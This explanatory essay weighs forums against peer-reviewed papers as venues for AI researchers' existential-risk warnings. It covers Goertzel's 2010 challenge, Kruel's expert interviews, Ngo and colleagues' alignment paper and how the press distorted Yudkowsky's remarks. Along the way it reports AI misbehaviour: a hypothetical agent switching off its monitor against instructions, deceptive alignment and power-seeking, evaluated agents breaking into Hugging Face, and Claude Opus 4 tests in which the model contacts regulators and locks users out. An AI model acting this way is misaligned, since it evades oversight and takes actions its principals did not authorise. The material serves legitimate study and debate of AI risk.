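# How AI researchers should voice fears of existential risk: informal forums or structured publications

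## What the dispute is about

Some AI researchers believe that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, but they disagree about how to say so. Some want to speak plainly in public places such as social media, podcasts and internet forums. Others think a claim this serious belongs in a carefully argued publication, because short remarks are easy to misquote or take out of context and hard to check. The worry is nearly as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced versions of it. It reached everyday conversation in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation post spread widely. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned from the post that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

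### The claim

The claim at issue is that AI may cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Both are called *existential risks*, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual scenario involves *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, and a failure of *alignment*, making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction, since people might live on in a marginal position they could not escape. Experts disagree about how likely these outcomes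 are. Bengio and colleagues report that some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about how AI researchers should voice fears of existential risk tend to mix up whether to voice them at all, in which venue, how precisely, and in whose name. The answers to these questions are largely independent.

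A researcher can take the risk seriously and still decide against speaking in public. In the discussion thread *safety researchers should take public stance*, employees of *frontier labs* (the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) argue about this choice. One commenter, who works at Google DeepMind, thought that a memo circulated inside a company might do more to change its culture than a public statement, which could reduce the employee's influence. Silence from fear of penalties or hostility, without an outright ban on speaking, is a *chilling effect*. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether researchers avoid speaking publicly out of such fear or because they think another approach would work better.

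The dispute is usually framed as a choice between two kinds of venue. An *informal forum* lets a researcher publish without prior review, as on social media, a blog, a discussion forum, a podcast or in an interview. A *structured publication* sets out definitions, premises, evidence and objections at length, and specialists usually review it before it appears. How much the difference matters depends on what the reader wants to know. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, whose list of prominent researchers with views on the subject included some who had written papers or books and others who had "just gone on the record". A remark is as good as a book for counting who is worried, but it is almost no use to someone who wants to check the reasoning.

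Precision is a separate issue. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) asks which event the speaker is predicting, by when, and on what kind of evidence. Evidence that AI could contribute to a major cyberattack, for example, doesn't establish how likely human extinction is. Someone who predicts extinction by 2030 has to argue that dangerous capabilities will exist, companies will deploy them, safeguards will fail and humanity will die out, all by that year. Researchers often skip these distinctions when they exchange estimates of *p(doom)*, slang for the probability a person assigns to AI causing a catastrophe, and they often leave the catastrophe undefined.

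A formal setting does not guarantee precision either. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in a large survey of AI researchers because its questions raised human extinction without naming a mechanism. A journal later published the survey. Expert bodies also define "loss of control" differently. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term wherever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An episode that people end after a few days might count under that definition, but under the one Bengio and colleagues use, it would count only if ending it had been extremely costly.

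The dispute also concerns whose view the audience is hearing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the September resignation post in a message quoted in Smith (2026), *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Within two sentences, he moves from "we really do earnestly believe" to "I personally think". A listener could take the first phrase for the company's position or the profession's. The DeepMind employee in *safety researchers should take public stance* advised audiences to assume that anyone who represents a large company before a large public audience is holding something back. Some texts do aim to speak for a profession. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by university professors and the heads of several frontier labs, is a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The *International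 AI Safety Report*, by contrast, states that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or any government behind it.

### The venues compared

In *peer review*, other specialists assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. A *preprint* is a paper posted publicly before or without peer review, often on the server arXiv. Both peer-reviewed papers and preprints may be *position papers*, which argue for a view and do not mainly report new results. The lengths and times below are rough, and exceptions are common.

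| Venue | Review before release | Length | Author's control over later versions | Main audience | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | None | A sentence to a few paragraphs | Can delete it, but not other people's copies | Anyone | Minutes |
| Podcast | Host's editing, sometimes the employer's | One to three hours | Little; others hold the recording and cut clips | Listeners with some prior interest | Days to weeks |
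| Forum essay | None, or comments from friends | 1,000 to 10,000 words | Can rewrite it at any time | Specialists and keen amateurs | Hours to weeks |
| Preprint | Moderators' check of topic and form | 10 to 60 pages | Can add versions; old ones stay public | Researchers, some journalists | Days |
| Company risk report | Company staff, sometimes outside evaluators | Tens to hundreds of pages | The company decides | Regulators, customers, researchers | Weeks to months |
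| Conference paper | Usually three or more specialists | About 10 pages plus appendices | Fixed, apart from corrections | Researchers | Four to eight months |
| Journal article | Usually two or more specialists, often in several rounds | 10 to 50 pages | Fixed, apart from corrections | Researchers | Months to two years |
| Expert report | Outside specialists, government nominees, industry, civil society | Often over 100 pages | Changes wait for the next edition | Policymakers | About a year |

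A statement's format doesn't always show how much review it received. According to the DeepMind employee, company communications departments often require the right to edit podcasts on which staff appear, and appearing without permission is more serious than posting something provocative on social media. A lab researcher's late-night post may therefore be closer to an unfiltered opinion than the same person's relaxed two-hour interview, although listeners would probably guess the reverse. A preprint looks like a reviewed paper and has the same structure, but it can be posted without any specialist approving its argument.

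Forum writers can edit their essays after posting them, which is good for the writers but not always for readers. A writer can correct a mistake within the hour, but can also remove a failed prediction without notice. When someone corrects a paper on arXiv, the old version remains available to everyone.

Informal posts can reach readers much faster than structured publications. Hubinger's endorsement appeared 83 minutes after the post it endorsed, and it had 42.4 million views when Smith wrote about it five days later. Davila Montenegro notes that the survey van Erven regretted ran in 2023 and came out in a journal in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* took about a year from planning to publication. Outside specialists read the early drafts. Then a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of industry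 and civil society read the consolidated draft.

Delays in publishing matter in a field that moves this fast. In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote, in a report he chaired, that AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, which would require a system to have the capability, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 21 September the UN Scientific Panel on AI had published a brief on the incident. In the press release, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that all three conditions had now come together in a real system. The brief contains no prediction of a severe loss of control, so it does not flatly contradict the February report. The panel published this quickly partly by releasing an "advance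 unedited version", so expert bodies can evidently publish in weeks or months if they give up some polish.

### One warning written three ways

In a hypothetical case, a researcher gives an AI agent 200 simulated software tasks, designed so that a monitoring program gets in the agent's way. The agent switches the monitor off in 14 of them, against instructions. From this and much other evidence, the researcher concludes that there is about a 10% chance that people permanently lose control of AI within ten years if companies hand their AI research to such agents before anyone can reliably catch this behaviour. The researcher thinks extinction could follow.

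As a social media post:

> Our AI agents are switching off the software that monitors them. If we keep going like this, AI could kill us all within ten years.

As the summary at the top of a forum essay:

> In 14 of 200 simulated tasks, an AI agent switched off the program monitoring it, against instructions. This worries me because companies plan to hand much of their AI research to agents like this one. If they do that before anyone can reliably catch such behaviour, I think there's about a 10% chance that we permanently lose control of AI within ten years. That number is my own judgement, not a result of the experiment. I think losing control could mean extinction, though it needn't. I'd worry a lot less if better monitoring made the behaviour go away.

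As the abstract of a paper:

> We test whether a language-model agent disables oversight that obstructs an assigned task. Across 200 simulated software tasks, the agent disabled a monitoring process in 14 (7%; 95% confidence interval 4.2–11.4%) despite explicit instructions not to. We designed the tasks to create this conflict, so the rate does not estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use, and we tested only one model. We argue that, if developers delegate AI research to such agents without more reliable monitoring, similar behaviour could contribute to a loss of human control that is difficult or impossible to reverse. We do not estimate how likely that outcome is.

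| Element of the warning | Post | Forum summary | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it happened | Missing | 14 of 200 | 14 of 200, with an interval |
| Artificial test conditions | Missing | "Simulated" only | Stated in full |
| "Could" | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Condition for catastrophe | Vague | Stated | Stated |
| Outcome | Everyone dies | Permanent loss of control, perhaps extinction | Loss of control that may be irreversible |
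| Date | Ten years | Ten years | Missing |
| Probability | Missing | 10%, marked as judgement | Declined |

The post does badly. It keeps "could", the word that Davila Montenegro wants editors to preserve because it separates a possible outcome from an inevitable one. But nothing else in the post marks that distinction, and anyone who repeats the post can drop the word. This is *out-of-context circulation*, the spread of a statement without its original qualifications, audience or purpose.

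The abstract's defect is less obvious. It describes the experiment better than the other two do, but it leaves out most of what the researcher fears, including extinction, the ten years and the 10%. A policymaker who read only the abstract might think its author was mildly concerned about a software bug. An author can put a personal estimate in a paper's discussion section, but convention discourages it.

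Publishing conventions do seem to preserve caveats. In a pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk in nine. None cited an independent check of its central claim, so careful wording doesn't show that a claim has been verified. Both figures are only indicative, because the study had one coder and ten papers.

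### The main positions

Each main position is firm on some of the four questions and flexible on others, so a person can hold more than one.

Nate Soares argues for speaking plainly everywhere. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, he urges people to state their real beliefs "loudly and often". He reasons that listeners treat a view as shameful when the speaker seems ashamed of it. Supporters of this approach also hope to move the *Overton window*, the range of opinions people can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme.

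Navaie holds that research claims, especially claims that a system is safe, need stronger evidence when the consequences of error would be worse and harder to reverse. Those who want rigorous publication first can extend this rule to warnings. Researchers would then set out their argument and let specialists attack it before taking it to the public.

A more flexible view is that wording and venue should suit the claim and the listener. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends avoiding jargon with newcomers and replacing "existential risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes", though "human extinction" leaves out a future in which people survive but lack control. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) advises language-technology researchers on interviews and published commentary because they get little other help with sudden press attention.

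Some critics would not promote claims of existential risk at all. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that talk of existential risk is overblown and serves regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), objects that company warnings draw attention away from damage AI is already doing. Lennard (2026) makes the same objection in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Alexander (2026) answers in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts without company ties are just as worried, and cites a survey of 1,580 researchers. But Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University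 College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers suggests most are not worried.

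## Writing the argument out for reviewers

Sceptics asked for a full written version of the argument that AI could cause human extinction more than a decade before a version of it appeared at a major machine-learning conference. An early request came from Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

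### Goertzel's challenge

Goertzel knew the people he was criticising. The Singularity Institute for AI, a nonprofit later renamed MIRI, had helped fund his open-source AGI project in 2008, and he held the title of director of research there for a while. When he later blogged about his AGI work, commenters influenced by the institute told him that building an AGI without a proof of its safety amounted to killing everyone, and one compared it to committing the Holocaust.

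In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, posted on 29 October 2010, Goertzel (2010) used "Scary Idea" to mean the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof that it is safe is highly likely to end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had written on related topics, but hadn't found a "clear logical argument" for the claim. He asked for a link to any such argument and promised to revise his post if he received one.

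Since he had no official argument to criticise, he put one together from conversations and online material. It had four premises:

- Random minds: a mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Fragile values: human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift towards values that have little room for us.
- Hard takeoff: past a certain level, an AGI is fairly likely to improve itself so quickly that people have little hope of stopping it.
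- Unproven designs: a hard takeoff that starts from a design without a safety proof will very probably produce an AGI with no respect for people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows if the premises hold. He found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible, but he thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff very unlikely before some AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point to be gradual. He had no strong opinion on how a takeoff would go if the AGI seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was.

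He also accepted that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. But he complained that showing a scary thing to be possible is "a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely".

Goertzel's method was weak because he was attacking his own paraphrase. In *Ben Goertzel*, a thread about the post on LessWrong (a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI risk), one reader objected to his version of the fragile-values premise. The reader worried mainly that it is hard to give an AGI roughly human values in the first place, and that most programmers underestimate how hard. The reader was less worried that those values would drift later. A design that kept an AGI's values stable would prevent drift, but it would make things worse if the values were wrong from the start. An authoritative text would have spared both sides the confusion, and three days after Goertzel's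 post someone on LessWrong published a wish list called "What I would like the SIAI to publish".

### Asking researchers by email

Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, had pointed the site's readers to Goertzel's post. In 2011 he started emailing questions to AI researchers and other experts. *Interview series on risks from AI* lists the people who replied, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Kruel told them he wasn't a journalist and was asking on behalf of a community blog. He asked when AI would match people at science and programming, how likely such an AI was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, and how likely human extinction was as a result.

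AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that Kruel interviewed 37 experts. Among those who gave full numerical answers, the median dates were 2025 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2035 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. Most respondents seem to have found extinction implausible.

It is hard to know what they were rejecting. Kruel's written question asked for the probability of extinction within 100 years as a result of self-modifying AI, but the formula he put next to it was for the probability of extinction *if* someone creates such an AI. A researcher who saw a 50% chance that anyone would build it, and a 10% chance of extinction if they did, could correctly have answered either 5% or 10%. The question also specified an AI that was not "provably non-dangerous", and Goertzel had already complained that people rarely explained what "provably" meant.

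Forum readers noticed some of these problems. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, a commenter advised Kruel to condense four of the questions and make them sound less loaded, because otherwise he might put researchers off serious discussion of the subject. The phrase "human-level intelligence" also caused repeated problems. In *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, XiXiDu defended the questions as neutral and pointed out that he had twice asked the forum to refine them and had changed them both times.

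A more basic misunderstanding shows up in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*. One of the experts, William Uther, thought AI would cause trouble less like the Terminator and more like the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water until the house floods. He found this less worrying, since the AI wouldn't be trying to hurt anyone. A reader replied that many people on LessWrong were worried about exactly that kind of AI, and that Uther hadn't considered how badly it could go wrong. So an expert who called extinction implausible may have been dismissing a scenario the forum didn't believe in either. A one-sentence question leaves out the argument behind it, and a respondent who has never read that argument will imagine a scenario from a film instead.

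### The papers and books that followed

A partial answer to Goertzel appeared the same year as his post, when the philosopher David Chalmers published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) in an academic journal. Chalmers used numbered premises to argue that, unless something gets in the way, human-level AI will arrive, followed by more capable AI and then far more capable AI. His argument bears on the hard-takeoff premise but does much less to show that such an AI would probably kill us. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a journal survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, mostly covered proposals for dealing with the danger.

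Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) came closer to what Goertzel had asked for. Bostrom argued that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and that almost any goal gives a powerful AI a reason to gather resources and protect itself. But he wrote before modern chatbots existed, and his argument is about intelligent agents in general.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) argues that most earlier writing on the problem relied on abstract concepts from older kinds of AI. It says that the writing that did deal with *deep learning*, the training of large neural networks on data, was very informal and hardly engaged with the technical literature. Its examples of this informal writing include a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo himself.

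### From forum essay to conference paper

*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* also began as an informal piece, which Ngo (2022) posted to a forum on 11 August. A preprint co-authored with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann followed on 30 August, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published a reviewed version in 2024. Ngo worked at OpenAI, Chan at UC Berkeley and Mindermann at Oxford. Comparing the versions shows how the claim developed, but not which changes the reviewers asked for, since the authors may have made some unprompted.

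Ngo and colleagues define their terms, whereas on social media "the AI wants power" can mean almost anything. They use *policy* for the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions. They call a policy goal-directed if it represents features of its environment that it could influence, represents which plans would lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses those predictions to pick actions that lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They also define *situational awareness* as a system's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances when it chooses actions, and note that this doesn't require consciousness. A critic who thinks that machines can't want anything has to explain which of the conditions for goal-directedness fails.

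The premises changed as well. The paper drops the argument about random minds and no longer relies on a hard takeoff. It starts instead from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. Raters can only reward what looks good to them, so a model with enough situational awareness could learn to exploit their blind spots and misbehave only where it expects nobody to notice. It could also learn goals that conflict with ours and carry over to new situations. Because resources and survival help with nearly any goal, such a model would tend to seek power. During training it might behave well simply because good behaviour gets it deployed, which the paper calls *deceptive alignment*.

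Each step then gets its own evidence.

| Premise | Some of the evidence offered | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Models will exploit their raters' blind spots knowingly | A simulated claw fooled raters by hovering between the camera and a ball; GPT-4 got 85% of questions about its own design and training right | Whether a model would use such knowledge to hide misbehaviour |
| Models will learn bad goals that carry over to new situations | An agent kept collecting keys it no longer needed; a model trained to follow English instructions also followed French ones | Whether large models plan towards goals at all, and whether those goals would be ambitious enough to threaten anyone |
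| Models with such goals will seek power | A theorem about optimal policies; larger models express more desire for resources | Whether real models resemble the optimal ones, and whether they would act on what they express |

The key-collecting agent shows the use and limits of this kind of evidence. Its designers rewarded it for opening boxes, and each box took one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the designers reversed the proportions, the agent went on collecting keys competently, although most were now useless. This demonstrates that a system can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, which some readers might have doubted. But the agent operated in a toy environment, and its behavior doesn't explain why a future system's goals would extend to running the world.

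The authors acknowledge some of these gaps. They say it is an important open question how far existing models of this kind plan towards goals. They report that GPT-4 could tell with 100% accuracy whether news articles might have been in its training data, which matters because deceptive alignment requires a model to recognise when training is over. But they note that they tested only whether the model could spot text incompatible with its original training.

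They also answer objections that an essayist might not bother with. One is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would understand what its developers meant. They reply that it may well understand, but that understanding a goal isn't the same as adopting it, and that a more capable model can do worse at the intended task because it is better at the task its developers accidentally specified. Another objection is that developers could keep training a model after release and correct bad behaviour as it appears. Their reply, in an endnote, is an experiment in which an agent learned to chop down trees and felled them all before it could learn to leave some to regrow.

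Finally, the conclusion became more cautious. Ngo had written in his forum essay that, without substantial action to prevent it, AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that are very undesirable for humans. In an early preprint, Ngo and colleagues wrote instead that AGIs "could learn to" do so. The ICLR abstract introduces the subject as "the technical difficulty of fine-tuning hypothetical AGI systems". It also omits the preprint abstract's sentence on how misaligned AGIs might irreversibly undermine human control over the world. The conference paper does discuss how AGIs might take control, but in an appendix.

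Ngo and colleagues kept the stronger language in the arXiv version of their paper. In the main body, they describe two takeover scenarios, one in which AI assistants gradually acquire control of large organisations and one involving new weapons, and they call the result "an existential threat to humanity". The arXiv text also refers to hypothesised "large-scale risks", while the conference paper refers to "large-scale tail risks", which are by definition unlikely. Like the abstract in the hypothetical monitoring case, the reviewed version gives a poorer idea of how worried its authors are.

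The paper meets about half of Goertzel's challenge. It gives a clear argument with explicit premises, but the argument supports only the claim that the feared outcome could happen, and Goertzel had asked whether it was likely.

### What reviewers can't do

Reviewers can check whether a theorem proves what an author takes it to prove, or whether a definition changes meaning halfway through, even though they can't check a prediction about an event that has never happened. A prediction of human extinction couldn't be checked afterwards either, because no one would be alive to do it.

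Goertzel proposed building weak AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and video-game characters, then studying their behaviour and basing a theory on the results. Ngo and colleagues agree that reasoning about things nobody has yet observed calls for caution, but they argue for doing it anyway because neural networks are too opaque to verify, new behaviours can appear with little warning and progress is fast. Both approaches have turned out to be partly right. Much of the evidence in Ngo and colleagues' paper comes from studying weak systems, but they needed a speculative argument to know which results mattered.

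Review is also slow. About 21 months passed between Ngo's forum essay and the conference, far longer than a conference paper usually takes, because the first conference rejected the paper. The delay let the authors test GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the meantime, on questions that had given inconclusive results with earlier models. But the field moved faster than the manuscript, and one endnote in the 2024 version still relies on answers from GPT-3, a model from 2020.

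The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected the paper in 2023. Ngo's account survives in *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a thread on a Reddit forum that exists to mock LessWrong and its circle. Ngo wrote that ICML allowed position papers, but told the authors that their key concerns were too "speculative" and that the paper was "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". The thread also quotes ICML's criteria, under which reviewers judged results by how far authors had objectively established them, by their potential impact, or both. An argument about future AGI does badly on the first criterion but could do very well on the second, so the outcome depended on which one the decision-makers cared about. ICML opened a separate track for position papers the following year, so they at least no longer competed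 directly with experiments and proofs.

Until October 2025, preprints offered a way round all this, but they mostly no longer do for arguments of this type. *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice on arXiv's blog, announced that the computer science category would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them and peer review was complete. Authors have to supply proof, and The Decoder reported that arXiv will probably reject submissions without it. According to 404 Media, arXiv blamed a flood of papers that language models had made quick and easy to write, and described the change as stricter enforcement of old rules. arXiv has since become stricter still, and CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension.

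If the October rule had applied in 2022, Ngo and his co-authors might have had to wait more than a year to post their preprint, assuming moderators classed it as a position paper, as the authors later did. Researchers can still post drafts on a personal website or a forum. The rule is meant to protect quality, but it may well send more speculative arguments to those places.

### Who has to prove what

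Goertzel and his commenters were also arguing about the burden of proof. The commenters thought the builder of an AGI should prove it safe, and one demanded 100% certainty. Goertzel thought people who tell a research field that its success will kill everybody should have a proper argument for saying so.

The argument for Goertzel's side is that false alarms can delay useful work, and that people stop listening after hearing several. Goertzel expected advanced AGI to help cure diseases, so he thought people would also die if it were delayed. He said, as provocatively as his critics had stated their own view, that anyone who avoids building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries is "killing my grandma".

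The case for the other side starts from how we treat engineers. We require a company to show that its bridge will stand before opening it, rather than requiring the people who live underneath to show that it will fall. Yudkowsky used a toll bridge to make a related point in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). It is cautious to assume that few drivers will come when forecasting revenue, but that far too many will come, in heavy trucks, when designing the bridge. Similarly, a prediction that AI will have modest effects may sound careful, but a developer who relies on it is not being careful.

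Part of this disagreement arises because different actions require different amounts of proof. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance that a new AI system permanently escapes human control. A researcher who announces that the system will kill us has gone far beyond the evidence. A company that releases the system has behaved much worse, since nobody would open a bridge with a 5% chance of collapse. Asking others to look into a possible danger requires less proof than either predicting a disaster or taking the risk. Someone who sees a crack in a bridge should tell the engineers about it without first spending a year writing a paper, but she should not announce that the bridge will fall.

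The harder disagreement is about what builders should have to show. Goertzel doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible. A proof applies to a mathematical model of the physical world, and our understanding of that world may change. Nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a precise goal, either. If he is right, requiring builders to prove safety amounts to a ban on building AGI, and people who want a ban should argue for one openly. A more attainable standard would require test results and independent checks, and more of them where a mistake would be worse and harder to undo, as Navaie proposes for safety claims.

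Ngo and colleagues lean towards putting the burden on builders. They call the deployment of power-seeking AGIs "an unacceptable risk", whether or not anyone can forecast the strategies those AGIs would use. It is reasonable not to demand a detailed forecast, since a weak chess player can predict losing to a grandmaster without predicting the moves. But their claim covers only AGIs that already seek power, and whether developers would build such systems is disputed.

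### Forum comments as peer review

Defenders of forums argue that comment threads serve the same purpose as peer review, but faster and in public. They are partly right. In his blog post, Goertzel sets out separate premises and objects to the step from "possible" to "likely", much as a referee would. A LessWrong reader then corrected one of his premises, and other readers found faults in Kruel's questions that he could fix before the next round of emails. Anyone can read these exchanges, whereas many journals keep their reviews private.

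Forum readers can also be as specific as a good referee. In *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, the LessWrong thread on Ngo's essay, one commenter doubted that developers would fix the weakness of human supervision by default. The commenter pointed out that researchers had published a method for learning from human preferences in 2017, and very few leading AI systems used it. This was a factual objection that the author could check, though it was soon out of date. By 2024 the published paper could describe RLHF as the cornerstone of aligning the best models.

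The usual reply is that forum reviewers select themselves. People who find the whole subject silly don't spend time on LessWrong, so an author there may get fifty comments on the details and none on whether the premises make sense. An outside theorist who posts a result of the form "if X, then Y" to readers who are sure that X is false may have to spend the entire thread defending X. The Reddit thread about the ICML rejection drew the opposite crowd from LessWrong's. Commenters mocked the sentence about losing human control, and one said that the point of gatekeepers is to keep the barbarians out. An author could learn very little from them about which premise was weak.

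Conferences select their reviewers too, mostly from people who already publish in the field, and those people may share its distaste for speculation. But an editor can assign a paper to someone who disagrees with it, and the author then has to address their objections to get it published, whereas an author on a forum can ignore even the best comment.

Forums could copy this by inviting a named critic and having the author reply in public. The Singularity Institute did something similar in January 2012, when its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, debated Goertzel in writing. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a list of points on which they agreed, including that humanity is on a risky course in general.

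## How an informal remark loses its qualifications

The LessWrong readers who corrected Goertzel could read his whole post. Most people who hear about a researcher's fears get only a sentence or two, second or third hand, from someone with a reason to repeat it.

An informal remark usually loses its qualifications in stages. A researcher makes it to an audience that knows roughly who is speaking and what the conversation is about. Somebody copies out the most striking sentence without the argument. An editor turns that sentence into a headline, which rarely has room for an "if" or a date. People repost the headline with their own comments, often without the speaker's name or job. Finally, an opponent or an official reacts to the version that reaches them. Not every remark goes through every step, but the losses are similar each time, and people who passed on Evan Hubinger's post in September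 2026 dropped a caveat in the same way.

Within three days, a qualified warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky became a news story about laughter at a press briefing. On 29 March 2023, TIME published his explanation of why he hadn't signed an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause, which he thought asked for too little. Many researchers, he wrote, expect that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The next day a reporter read out those last six words at a White House briefing, and the transcript records laughter (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). By 1 April the Independent had published a report about the laugh, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023).

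| Version | What would kill everyone | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME, 29 March | Building superhumanly smart AI in roughly current circumstances | The most likely result |
| Reporter at the White House, 30 March | AI development without an indefinite pause | Certain |
| Headline on Asher's report, 1 April | AI development | Left as a question |

The reporter's version had some basis, since Yudkowsky did want an indefinite moratorium. But Yudkowsky was writing about a machine nobody had built, and a listener could easily have thought he meant the chatbots already on sale. The press secretary replied that the government had a "comprehensive process" and had "seen the letter". Yudkowsky had declined to sign that letter, so the press secretary was answering a different and milder argument.

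Corrections spread less easily than mistakes. The author can correct the original, but not the copies. A correction is also longer and duller than the mistake, and people who enjoyed the mistake have little reason to share the correction. If the author deletes the original, later readers can't compare it with the correction. This is mostly reasoning from how people share things, because the cases below don't include audience figures. In one of them, the correction did rather well.

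### Yudkowsky's airstrike passage

In the same article, Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on new large training runs, a limit on the computing power used in any training run, to be lowered over time, and tracking of every GPU sold (GPUs are the chips used to train AI). If a country outside the agreement was building a large GPU cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger from large training runs.

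VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". In the original, the strike is on a building, and the nuclear risk comes from the other side's retaliation. VICE's version has Yudkowsky's own side threatening countries with nuclear attack merely for doing research.

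The headline is easier to defend than the sentence, because Yudkowsky had asked governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and he expects advanced AI to cause extinction under present conditions. VICE also quoted the original passage further down the page, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch.

Yudkowsky responded with two long notes on Twitter. In the first, dated 30 March, he argued that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that a writer who proposes one should admit this openly. He thought that calling this "violence" ignored the difference between lawful and unlawful force and punished him for being frank. In the second, a day later, he denied having suggested nuclear strikes. He also restated the disputed sentence, adding in square brackets that the other country would be the one to initiate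 the nuclear exchange.

That addition is five words long in his note, and it would have improved the article. Yudkowsky thought his meaning was obvious to anyone who hadn't already been told what to see, and it probably is to someone reading slowly. But he tells governments to be ready to bomb things and then mentions a nuclear exchange without specifying who fires first, so a reader in a hurry has to guess.

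In the notes, Yudkowsky also confirmed much of what had alarmed people, so critics still had plenty to object to. He agreed that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten a country that had never signed its treaty, but he stood by the idea. A copy of the article with both notes appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worry about AI and probably needed the clarification less than most people.

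### Bowman's deleted post

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, posted on X about Claude Opus 4 when the company released it in May 2025. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* preserves the wording. Bowman wrote that if the model "thinks you're doing something egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial, it "will use command-line tools to contact the press, contact regulators" and try to lock you out of the relevant systems.

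He was describing tests. Their conditions are in the system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. Testers put Claude in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it a command line to run programs, and included phrases such as "take initiative" or "act boldly" in its standing instructions. In the main example, Claude works for a simulated drug company and is instructed to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. It discovers that executives plan to hide 55 serious adverse events from regulators, then emails two government agencies and copies in a news organisation.

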